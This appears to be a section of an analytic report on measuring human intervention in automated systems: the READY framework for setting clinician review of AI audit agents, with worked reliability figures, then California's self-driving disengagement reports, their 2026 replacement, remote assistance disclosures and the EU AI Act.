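Drift2Act had one violation on a second image task and none on a third. Its rate of unnecessary intervention was 9% to 13% across the three tasks, compared with 80% to 85% for constant adaptation. Recovery took 54 steps when labels arrived without delay and 78 steps when they arrived 100 steps late.

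The published formula for the bound can't have produced these results, though. Drift2Act requests at most 64 labels at a time. Even if all 64 cases were correct, the allowance for sampling error would be about 30 percentage points, so the bound would exceed the 20% target and the system would hand off cases permanently. It would need at least 173 labels with no errors to operate normally. The experiments must have used a tighter bound or more labels than the paper describes.

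Lamaakal and colleagues also include a minimum coverage in their safety requirement, so a system can't meet it by abstaining on nearly everything. This is stricter than CSA's second condition, which a system could satisfy by releasing one answer in a thousand. But they report neither the minimum they used nor the share of cases handed off, so readers can't tell how much of the work the model still did.

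## Setting the amount of human review before deployment with READY

The main result of READY (Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment) is the share of cases sent to people, which Drift2Act doesn't report. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) look for the lowest-cost review policy under which an agent and its reviewers together reach a stated reliability, meaning the share of cases that end correctly. Chow's rule assigns a penalty to each error, whereas READY lets the operator set the overall reliability. The study counts all errors equally, though an operator could add a separate limit on severe ones.

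Most of the authors work at Scale AI, which sells AI evaluation and so gains if businesses come to expect this kind of test.

### Three phases, with a clinical audit as the example

In the first phase, the agent works through real cases and an evaluator scores them. The study uses 750 cases from the benchmark in *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Each case asks a question about one hospital patient's past record, such as whether someone in intensive care developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. To answer that question, the agent has to find the patient's readings of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail. An injury means that creatinine rose at least 0.3 mg/dL above the baseline, or to at least 1.5 times that level.

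Suppose the baseline is 1.0. If any reading after the scan is 1.4, the right verdict is "Yes". If there are two readings and both are 1.1, it is "No". If there is only one reading and it is 1.1, the verdict is "Indeterminate: Lack of Data", because the peak may have fallen between blood tests. If the patient is on long-term dialysis, the thresholds don't apply and the verdict is "Indeterminate: Medically Ambiguous". The agent also reports its confidence in the verdict as a percentage.

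In the second phase, researchers choose the policy using a random half of the cases (375). The system accepts every verdict whose stated confidence is at or above a threshold and sends the rest to a clinician. Because the threshold is applied after the agent has finished, researchers can try every threshold on the same saved runs. They pick the one that sends the fewest cases to review while keeping estimated reliability at least five percentage points above the target. If every review costs the same, this is also the cheapest policy.

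In the third phase, they freeze the threshold and apply it to the other 375 cases. The policy qualifies only if a cautious estimate of its reliability reaches the target. If the policy fails, the operator is not allowed to adjust the threshold and try again on the same cases.

### The reliability of an agent and its reviewers

Reliability is a weighted average of the work the system accepts and the work it sends to people:

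reliability = coverage × accuracy of accepted work + (1 − coverage) × review effectiveness

Suppose a system accepts 70% of cases and is right on 80% of those, and reviewers correctly resolve 95% of the rest. Reliability is then 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.95 = 84.5%. Reliability falls to 80% if review effectiveness is 80%, and to 74% if it is 60%.

Review effectiveness is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, including those the agent already had right, so it differs from the share of errors that reviewers correct. If the agent was right on half of the cases sent to review, a reviewer who approves everything has an effectiveness of 50%, and reliability is 71%, the same as with no review. A reviewer who corrects only 13.6% of the errors, as the testers in the Claude Code study did, would raise effectiveness to 56.8% and reliability to 73%.

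The formula also limits reliability, because an average can't exceed the larger of its parts. If reviewers are right 90% of the time and the accepted work is less accurate than that, no threshold gives a reliability above 90%. Chatrath and colleagues assume 90% reviewer accuracy throughout their main analysis because no clinician reviewed the cases that the policies escalated.

### From an assumption about people to a requirement

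For example, in the final test at a 76% target, Claude Sonnet 5's policy accepted 264 of the 375 held-out cases and sent the other 111 (29.6%) to review. Of the accepted verdicts, 221 (83.7%) were right, which gives an estimated reliability of 85.6%.

That estimate could be lucky, so the test replaces 83.7% with a lower confidence bound. This is the lowest true accuracy at which 221 or more correct verdicts out of 264 would still have a 5% chance of occurring, and here it is about 79.5%. The bound on reliability is therefore 0.704 × 0.795 + 0.296 × 0.90 = 82.6%, and the policy qualifies. (The calculation treats the share sent to review as fixed, contrary to the paper's own description of the method, but this makes little difference here.)

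The same equation can be solved for the review effectiveness at which the bound exactly meets the target:

break-even effectiveness = (target − coverage × lower bound on accepted accuracy) / (1 − coverage)

For Sonnet 5 this is 67.7%. The hospital has to show that its clinicians are right on at least that share of the cases this policy sends them, rather than assume they are right 90% of the time. It can check this by having experts re-examine a sample of those cases.

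The size of that sample depends heavily on how far the reviewers' effectiveness exceeds the policy's break-even point. If reviewers got 18 of 20 sampled cases right, that would be enough to establish an effectiveness of at least 67.7% with 95% confidence. GPT-5.4's policy has a break-even effectiveness of 80.5%, which 54 correct out of 60 would be enough to establish. GPT-5.6-Luna's policy breaks even at 89.0%, so a hospital whose reviewers are right 90% of the time would need to check about 2,500 cases to show that they exceed it.

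### Sixteen systems at a 76% target

Each of the 16 systems in the study combines a model with the software that runs it. The table shows nine of them, ordered by the share of cases sent to review, which is the intervention rate here. Accuracy and ranking quality come from the half of the cases used to choose the policy, and the other columns come from the held-out half. Ranking quality is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half, so random confidence scores would give about 50%.

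| System | Accuracy alone | Ranking quality | Sent to review | Lower bound on reliability | Break-even effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 65% | 10.9% | 72.5% (fails) | none |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 65% | 21.3% | 81.1% | 66.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.7% | 68% | 22.4% | 80.7% | 69.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 68% | 29.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 66.4% | 68% | 33.9% | 77.7% | 85.1% |
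| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 60% | 39.2% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 65% | 41.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| Qwen-3.7-Plus | 66.4% | 71% | 61.9% | 85.1% | 75.2% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 56% | 100% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

GLM-5.2 is the only one of the 16 that fails. Its policy needed the least review, and its estimated reliability of 76.2% was just above the target, but the lower bound was below it. Better reviewers wouldn't change the result, because they would see only 41 of the 375 cases. Even if they got all 41 right, the lower bound would reach only 73.6%.

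Gemini-3.1-Pro formally qualifies, with the highest reliability in the table, because its policy sends every case to a clinician. Its 90% reliability is therefore just the assumed effectiveness of the reviewers. Its confidence took only five values across the 750 cases, and no threshold short of full review met the requirement on the first half. Chatrath and colleagues mark this result as "not a deployment", but anyone who counted only passes would miss it. The number of passes can even rise when reviewers are assumed to be less effective. At an assumed effectiveness of 80%, all 16 systems qualify at the 76% target, but nine of them do so by sending everything to review.

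Accuracy and ranking quality were almost unrelated across the systems (a correlation of −0.12), so an accuracy leaderboard is a poor guide to which agents rank their good work above their bad. Better ranking also doesn't guarantee less review at any one target. Qwen-3.7-Plus ranked its verdicts better than MiniMax-M3 did, with the same accuracy, yet it needed nearly twice as much review because the next threshold available to it overshot the target by 11 points. At a target of 71%, Qwen needed less review than MiniMax, 22.7% compared with 33.9%.

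Over 31 targets and all 16 systems, 95% of policies qualified with the second phase's five-point margin and 46% without it. A threshold that just meets the target on one set of cases will often miss it on the next. The margin also means more human review at high targets. To qualify at 85%, a policy must first reach 90% on the development cases, which is as good as the reviewers, and at that level every system sends more than 90% of its cases to review.

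### Two systems with nearly the same accuracy

The paper's main example compares GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, which were 72.8% and 72.5% accurate on the first half. At the 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed review on 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 29.6%. The published figures are detailed enough to reconstruct the outcomes of the 375 held-out cases.

| | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted and right | 178 | 221 |
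| Accepted and wrong | 50 | 43 |
| Reviewed, agent was wrong | 65 | 50 |
| Reviewed, agent was right | 82 | 61 |
| Accepted-failure rate | 13.3% | 11.5% |
| Selective risk | 21.9% | 16.3% |

Both policies catch a little over half of the agent's errors, but GPT-5.4's policy uses 147 reviews and Sonnet 5's uses 111. Under both policies, the agent had been right in about 55% of the cases sent to a clinician.

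The table also gives the break-even figures as the share of errors reviewers must correct. If clinicians never changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, they would have to correct about 28% of the errors they see for Sonnet 5's policy to qualify, and about 56% for GPT-5.4's. If they corrected only 13.6%, neither policy would qualify.

*READY or Not* doesn't report monetary costs, but the benchmark paper reports that an average run cost $0.92 with Sonnet 5 and $0.73 with GPT-5.4. Sonnet 5 costs 19 cents more per run but lowers the review rate by 9.6 percentage points, so it is cheaper overall whenever a review costs more than about $2, as a clinician's time certainly does.

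The two systems tie only on the half of the cases used to choose the policies, though. On the held-out half, Sonnet 5 was right on 75.2% of cases and GPT-5.4 on 69.3%, so routing doesn't fully explain their difference in reliability there. The gap in the amount of human review also depends on how accurate reviewers are assumed to be. It is 27 points if they are right 80% of the time (68.8% against 41.6%) and less than two points if they are always right (27.2% against 25.6%).

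Both systems in this pair qualified, so their verdicts were the same and only the amount of review differed. *Introducing READY*, Scale AI's announcement by Xue, Chatrath and Zhu, nevertheless presents the pair as evidence that "Identical benchmark scores can have opposite deployment verdicts".

### Indeterminate verdicts and escalation

In READY, an indeterminate verdict can be the correct and complete answer, and it is then scored as a success. In most of the cases discussed earlier, by contrast, an agent that declines to answer has intervened on its own run. The reference verdict is indeterminate in 150 of READY's 750 cases, so counting such verdicts as interventions would give a perfect agent an intervention rate of 20%. Escalation depends only on the agent's stated confidence, so a clinician reviews a low-confidence "Yes" but not a high-confidence "Lack of Data".

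Chatrath and colleagues expected that treating indeterminate verdicts as low-confidence ones would waste reviewers' time. They tested this with a policy that sends every indeterminate verdict to review, along with any "Yes" or "No" below the confidence threshold. It needed slightly less review on average than the original policy, 48.9% of cases against 53.0% across all targets and systems, because indeterminate verdicts were right only 49% of the time, compared with 76% for definite ones. The distinction matters for scoring, but the type of verdict still helps identify which cases need review. They suggest that a policy using both verdict type and confidence would do better than one using either alone.

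The agents more often made the opposite mistake, giving a definite verdict when the case called for an indeterminate one. In the benchmark study, the 16 systems did this in 21% to 55% of such cases, while they gave an indeterminate verdict in 7% to 17% of the cases the record could settle.

One such case shows that confidence can fail to separate right verdicts from wrong ones. A patient with liver cirrhosis was admitted confused, and the agent had to decide whether the record established the cause. The patient had fluid in the abdomen, which can become infected and cause confusion, but nobody had sampled it, so the right verdict was "Lack of Data". Thirteen systems instead gave a definite verdict, with confidence between 78% and 100%. The three systems that were right were 95%, 50% and 0% confident. A confidence threshold of 75% would have accepted all thirteen wrong verdicts and sent two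 of the three right ones to a clinician.

Running the agent again would rarely expose errors like these. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times each on 148 of the cases, and each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times on 14% to 21% of them.

### Whether clinicians would be right 90% of the time

The benchmark study partly tests the assumed effectiveness of human review. Two clinicians who independently judged the same 25 cases agreed on 80% of them. In a larger sample of 70 cases, each judged by one clinician, the verdict matched the reference in 64 (91%).

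The second figure offers only limited support for the assumption because the reference verdicts come from AI. Three systems voted on each case, and clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three disagreed. Clinicians matched the reference every time when the three systems were unanimous, but only 75% of the time when the systems split two to one. Cases that an agent is unsure about are more likely to be ones that split the systems, so 90% is probably optimistic for the cases a policy escalates. At 75%, Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify, but GPT-5.4's would not.

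Two of the three voting systems, GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro, were also among the 16 tested, which may flatter their accuracy a little.

An agent can also reach a correct verdict through a bad investigation, such as by inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone. When Chatrath and colleagues counted a case as successful only if the agent had avoided such prohibited shortcuts, the average review rate rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. To meet the 76% target under this criterion, Sonnet 5 needed a review rate of 41.6% and GPT-5.4 needed 46.9%, while two more Gemini systems could meet it only by sending every case to review.

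### What a qualification covers

A target of 76% is low for clinical work because it allows nearly one audit in four to be wrong. It is also about what the best agents achieve unaided. GPT-5.5 was right on 76.5% of the held-out cases with no review, so much of the review at this target is needed only for statistical confidence that the target is met. At a target of 80%, GPT-5.5 needs review on 38% of cases. Under the study's assumptions, a hospital that wanted 90% would have to review every case.

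The policy also acts only after the run has ended. This suits an audit, whose only product is a report, but an airline's agent would already have cancelled the ticket by the time a person saw the case. READY's definitions allow for review in the middle of a run, but the study doesn't test it. Doing so would take much more work, because a correction changes what the agent does next, and the researchers would have to rerun the agent for every policy they compared.

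A profile holds only for the kind of cases in the sample. These came from a single hospital, and the benchmark balances them across verdicts instead of matching how often each verdict occurs in practice. They also cover 25 audit questions that vary widely in difficulty. The average accuracy of the 16 systems was 92% on the easiest question and 37% on the hardest, which concerns a severity score for pneumonia. A hospital that used an agent mainly for the pneumonia audit would learn little from the overall figures, and the benchmark has too few cases to qualify each audit separately. With about 15 held-out cases per question, even 14 correct verdicts would give a lower bound of only 72%.

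*RISED* (Bellibatlu, 2026) gives a pass a narrower meaning. In its numerical test for clinical AI, a pass only permits a silent trial, where the system runs alongside normal care without influencing it. If clinicians also reviewed the escalated cases during such a trial, it would measure how effective their review is, which the READY study does not do.

Drift can invalidate a qualification without changing the review rate. Sonnet 5's accuracy on accepted cases could fall from 84% to 70% before the estimated reliability dropped to 76%. If its stated confidence stayed the same, the system would still send 29.6% of cases to review. A model update that made the agent less confident but no less accurate would send more cases to human review for no benefit.

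READY ties each profile to specific versions of the agent, its tools, the scoring rules and the case population. If only the target, the review cost or the assumed effectiveness changes, the operator can recalculate from saved runs, although the framework requires fresh held-out cases for a new threshold. If the model, the tools or the mix of cases changes materially, the operator has to run the agent again and repeat the qualification. The paper does not specify how an operator should detect a change in the cases. Clinicians could check a random sample of accepted verdicts every month. In a sample of 100, about 16 errors would be normal for Sonnet 5's policy, and about 30 would mean that the policy had no margin left.

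## California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars

READY estimates how much human help an agent needs before deployment. California collected a similar figure for a decade. Companies testing self-driving cars on its roads had to tell the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) each time automated driving ended for safety reasons or because of a technical failure, and the DMV released the reports every year. In April 2026 the DMV replaced the requirement because, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the counts "did not provide meaningful safety insights".

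### What companies had to report

The old rule, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, defined a disengagement as a deactivation of the autonomous mode when the technology detected a failure or when safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. For a car with no driver, it meant a deactivation required for the safety of the car, its occupants or the public.

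Every company with a testing permit filed a report by 1 January, covering the twelve months to the end of November. It described each disengagement by:

- the type of road, such as a freeway, street or parking facility
- whether the car had a driver at the time, and whether it could operate without one
- who initiated the disengagement (the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger)
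- the cause, in language a non-technical person could follow

The report also gave the miles each car drove in autonomous mode each month. Manufacturers didn't have to include what would have happened if nobody had taken over, so readers couldn't tell which takeovers were necessary.

The rule covered only testing on California's public roads. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) lists private roads, other states and simulation among the exclusions. It also lists all driving under a deployment permit, which a company needs to offer its cars commercially. A 2024 bill, the California Legislature's *CA AB3061*, would have extended disengagement reporting to deployed cars from July 2025, but the DMV still listed them as exempt in February 2026.

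That exemption became very important. Waymo, the largest robotaxi company, reported about 3.3 million test miles in California for the year to November 2025. By February 2026, its whole fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

### Miles per disengagement

Journalists and campaigners usually divide a company's test miles by its disengagements. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, published the DMV figures below in *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*.

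| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Zoox, 2025 | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Nuro, 2025 | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |
| Nuro, 2024 | 210,544 | 103 | 2,044 |

Zoox drove three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. If disengagements occur independently, the 95% interval is about 39,000 to 99,000 miles per disengagement for Zoox and 17,000 to 22,000 for Waymo. Small mileages are much less informative. A company that drove 5,000 miles without a disengagement could still have a true rate of one every 1,700 miles.

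The group mistook an average for a maximum when it wrote in its headline that Nuro "could not go 700 miles" without human intervention. If disengagements came at random, once every 646 miles on average, about a third of the gaps between them would be longer than 700 miles.

Even a precisely measured disengagement rate depends on where the cars drive. Suppose a car disengages once every 50,000 miles on freeways and once every 5,000 miles on city streets. A fleet that does 20% of its driving on freeways will average about 6,100 miles per disengagement. If it moves to 80% freeway driving, the average rises to about 17,900, though the cars are no better on either kind of road.

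A state order can also change the mix of driving. In November 2026 the DMV barred Waymo's cars from California's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard" after recent incidents, as Kelety (2026) reported in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo's figures from before and after the ban will cover different kinds of driving.

The instructions a company gives its test drivers can matter even more. In this hypothetical example, each fleet drives a million miles and meets 100 situations that would end in a crash if nobody acted. Every takeover counts as a disengagement.

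| Instruction to drivers | Crashes prevented | Unnecessary takeovers | Miles per disengagement | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take over at any doubt | 95 | 900 | 1,005 | 5 |
| Take over only when the danger is clear | 95 | 100 | 5,128 | 5 |
| Give the car every chance to recover | 80 | 50 | 7,692 | 20 |

The figure improves fivefold between the top two rows, but safety does not change. The last fleet has the best figure but four times as many crashes.

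### What the reports were good for

The public had few other regular sources of information about these tests. Hawkins, in *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, described the reports as a reminder of how little there is to measure the success of autonomous vehicles. They came out every year, covered every company with a permit, and gave a cause for each disengagement. The DMV said they were meant to give insight into each company's operations and were "not designed for comparative analysis" between companies.

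Interventions are also much more common than serious crashes, so they can reveal a change after far fewer miles. Consumer Watchdog quotes the research organisation RAND as saying that a fully autonomous fleet would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, to demonstrate its safety in terms of deaths and injuries. Nuro's disengagement rate roughly tripled in a year, and with 103 events in one year and 244 in the other, the change is far too large to be chance. The cars didn't necessarily get worse, because Nuro may have tested new software, driven harder routes or used more cautious drivers. But a regulator has good reason to ask why the rate rose, and could start with the stated causes.

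### How the count can mislead

Companies had considerable freedom in applying the definition. Consumer Watchdog's *What We Can Learn About Autonomous Progress From California Disengagement Reports* notes that one company may report an event that another omits, and that engineers sometimes disengage on purpose to validate a system. In the first reports, Bosch listed 625 disengagements in 942 miles, or about one every mile and a half (ITS International, *Autonomous car data released*, 2016). A rate like that probably reflects how a company tests and counts more than how well its car drives.

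The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* says the old rule required companies to report any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions", but the rule's text covered only detected failures and takeovers needed for safety. A company that followed the DMV's description would have reported many more events than one that followed the text.

A letter from Senator Markey's office gives a possible example of the effect. A former remote operator for Waymo reportedly said in 2021 that he had to disengage the system and intervene about 30 times a day, but Waymo reported 21 disengagements in more than 600,000 miles for all of 2020. The letter says the reason for the difference is unclear. Most of the operator's interventions may not have met California's definition of a disengagement, or they may have happened outside the state.

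Publishing the number of takeovers also gives companies a reason to discourage them, as in the last row of the hypothetical table. Collision reports offer some protection against this. According to the California DMV, companies testing in the state must separately report every collision that causes injury, death or property damage, so a company whose drivers waited too long to take over would eventually report more collisions. But this evidence comes only after the harm, and it may take years to accumulate for a small fleet.

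Disengagement counts are hard to validate against crashes because alert test drivers produce more disengagements and fewer crashes, while poor software produces more of both. The correlation could therefore be positive, negative or close to zero, depending on whether driver alertness or software quality varies more between companies. A fairer test would simulate what the car would have done in recorded takeovers had the driver not intervened. This would estimate how many takeovers were necessary, but its accuracy would depend on how well the simulation predicted the behaviour of the car and everyone around it.

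Opoku and Banahene's reporting protocol for agents would have required the disengagement reports to include the accepted-failure rate alongside the intervention rate. For a test car, an accepted failure is a crash or other failure that occurred because nobody took over in time. California collected collisions and disengagements, but in separate reports.

### What the 2026 rules changed

On 28 April 2026, the California DMV adopted new regulations that replace disengagements with a narrower measure, the "dynamic driving task performance relevant system failure". Industry commenters had argued for a narrower measure to avoid what they considered burdensome reporting of routine events, and the DMV agreed. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines such a failure as a malfunction that prevents the automated system from reliably doing its part of the driving, including cases where its performance is degraded.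 A company must report each time a test driver takes over in response to one.

The table, based on the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), summarises the reports now required. Level 3, 4 and 5 cars all drive themselves, but only Level 3 cars need a person in the driver's seat who is ready to take over.

| Report | During testing | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| System failures that led to a takeover | Monthly, for cars with a test driver | Quarterly, for Level 3 cars |
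| Immobilisations (a driverless car stops and needs manual intervention) | Monthly, for driverless cars | Quarterly, for Level 4 and 5 cars |
| Hard braking | Monthly | Not required |
| Miles travelled | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Collisions | Within days, with updates | Within days, with updates |
| Police notices of traffic violations | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent | Within 72 hours, or 24 if urgent |

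The new rules therefore still require companies to report mileage, collisions and a plain-language cause for each takeover. Companies no longer have to report who initiated the takeover, and they must give exact coordinates instead of the type of road, which an analyst can work out from the coordinates. The largest addition is regular reporting on deployed cars.

Collision reporting began immediately. The DMV's memo sets 26 August 2026 as the start of monthly reporting and 30 September as the deadline for the first quarterly report. The last annual disengagement reports cover testing through November 2025, so neither series appears to cover the several months in between. The two series also count different events, so they can't be combined into a single trend.

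The narrower definition removes some noise but may remove useful information too. Suppose a car's sensors and software work normally, but it misjudges a cyclist's intentions and the driver brakes. Under the old rule this was a disengagement, because safe operation required the takeover. Under the new one, the company has to decide whether a bad judgement is a "malfunction". An AI agent that confidently does the wrong thing raises the same difficulty, because its log shows no malfunction.

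Under the new rule, companies must report every system failure "irrespective of the results of simulations" that predict how the event would have ended. A company can no longer leave out a takeover because its own simulation suggests that the car would have handled the situation. But companies don't have to give the simulation's result on the form, so the reports still don't show which takeovers were necessary.

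Companies also still have an incentive to keep the count low. A company that applies to test without a driver must submit its system failures from the previous year, so the number can affect whether it gets the permit.

Two of the new reports measure the disruption caused by the car's own caution. When a driverless car can't continue, it should bring itself to a stable stop, which is a form of abstention. Stopping may protect the passengers but block other road users. An immobilisation report must include how many minutes the car was stopped and whether it was blocking an emergency vehicle, interfering with an emergency scene or standing on rail tracks. San Francisco's transport agency, SFMTA, supported requiring these details because they help to assess the effect on emergency responders, rail services and other street users.

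Companies must report hard braking only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 miles per hour. They must name the object that made the car brake, and one option is "no recognized object". Counting those cases would give a rough measure of needless braking, the driving equivalent of over-abstention.

The reporting sections of the new rules specify what companies must submit, but they don't require the DMV to publish it. The old disengagement rule didn't require publication either, but the DMV released those reports anyway. If it doesn't publish the monthly data, the public will know less than before, even though regulators will know more.

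### Remote assistance

A driverless car's disengagement count can fall simply because nobody is in the driver's seat to take over. Much of the human help comes from remote staff instead, and California's new rules distinguish two roles for them.

A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car in real time from somewhere else. A remote assistant gives the car information, advice or a new goal while the automated system keeps driving. If construction blocks a street, for example, an assistant might confirm that the car can use another lane.

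Remote assistance also shifts much of the responsibility for noticing problems from a person to the car. A test driver watches the road and can catch an error that the car hasn't detected. Remote assistance usually begins when the car requests it, so it usually works only if the car detects that it needs help. A low rate of requests could mean that the car rarely needs help or that it often fails to detect when it does.

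The truck company Aurora told Senator Markey's office that its specialists can only advise, and that the truck acts on a suggestion only if it can find a safe way to do it. Waymo also describes its assistants' role as advice. According to The Verge, Waymo has a tool that specially trained US staff could use to prompt a car stopped on a highway to creep forward at 2 miles per hour, but it had used the tool only in training when it described it to Markey.

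In February 2026 Senator Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how many assistance sessions they had per mile or per trip, and what share of sessions changed how the vehicle drove. Together, the answers would have separated requests for help from help that made a difference. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene, according to the investigation report by Markey's office. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) also reported the refusals. Waymo called its number of sessions per mile "not material".

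Waymo's disclosed staffing limits how much help its cars can receive. About 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Together they work 11,760 hours a week, during which Waymo provides more than 400,000 rides. If each assistant helps one car at a time, the average ride can receive at most about 1 minute 46 seconds of help. If the average session lasted 30 seconds, that would allow at most about three and a half sessions per ride. The true number is probably much lower, since the calculation assumes that assistants are never idle. The staffing figures therefore can't show whether sessions occur on every ride or on one ride in a hundred.

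California's new reports won't show how often cars receive remote assistance. A company applying for a permit must submit a safety case, a structured argument that includes what triggers remote assistance and how quickly staff respond. In an immobilisation report, the company must state whether remote assistance tried to move the car. But if a remote assistant answers a car's question and the car drives on, the session doesn't appear in any of the regular reports.

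### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates human intervention mainly through design and record-keeping. Article 12 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, to log events automatically. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee such a system, override its output and stop it. Under Article 72, the provider must collect and analyse data on the system's performance after release. (Self-driving cars fall mostly under separate vehicle-approval law.)

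None of these articles requires anyone to publish an intervention rate. A provider could calculate one from its logs, but the Act sets no common definition or unit, so two providers' figures might not be comparable.

The 2024 text applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to most high-risk uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in certain regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.
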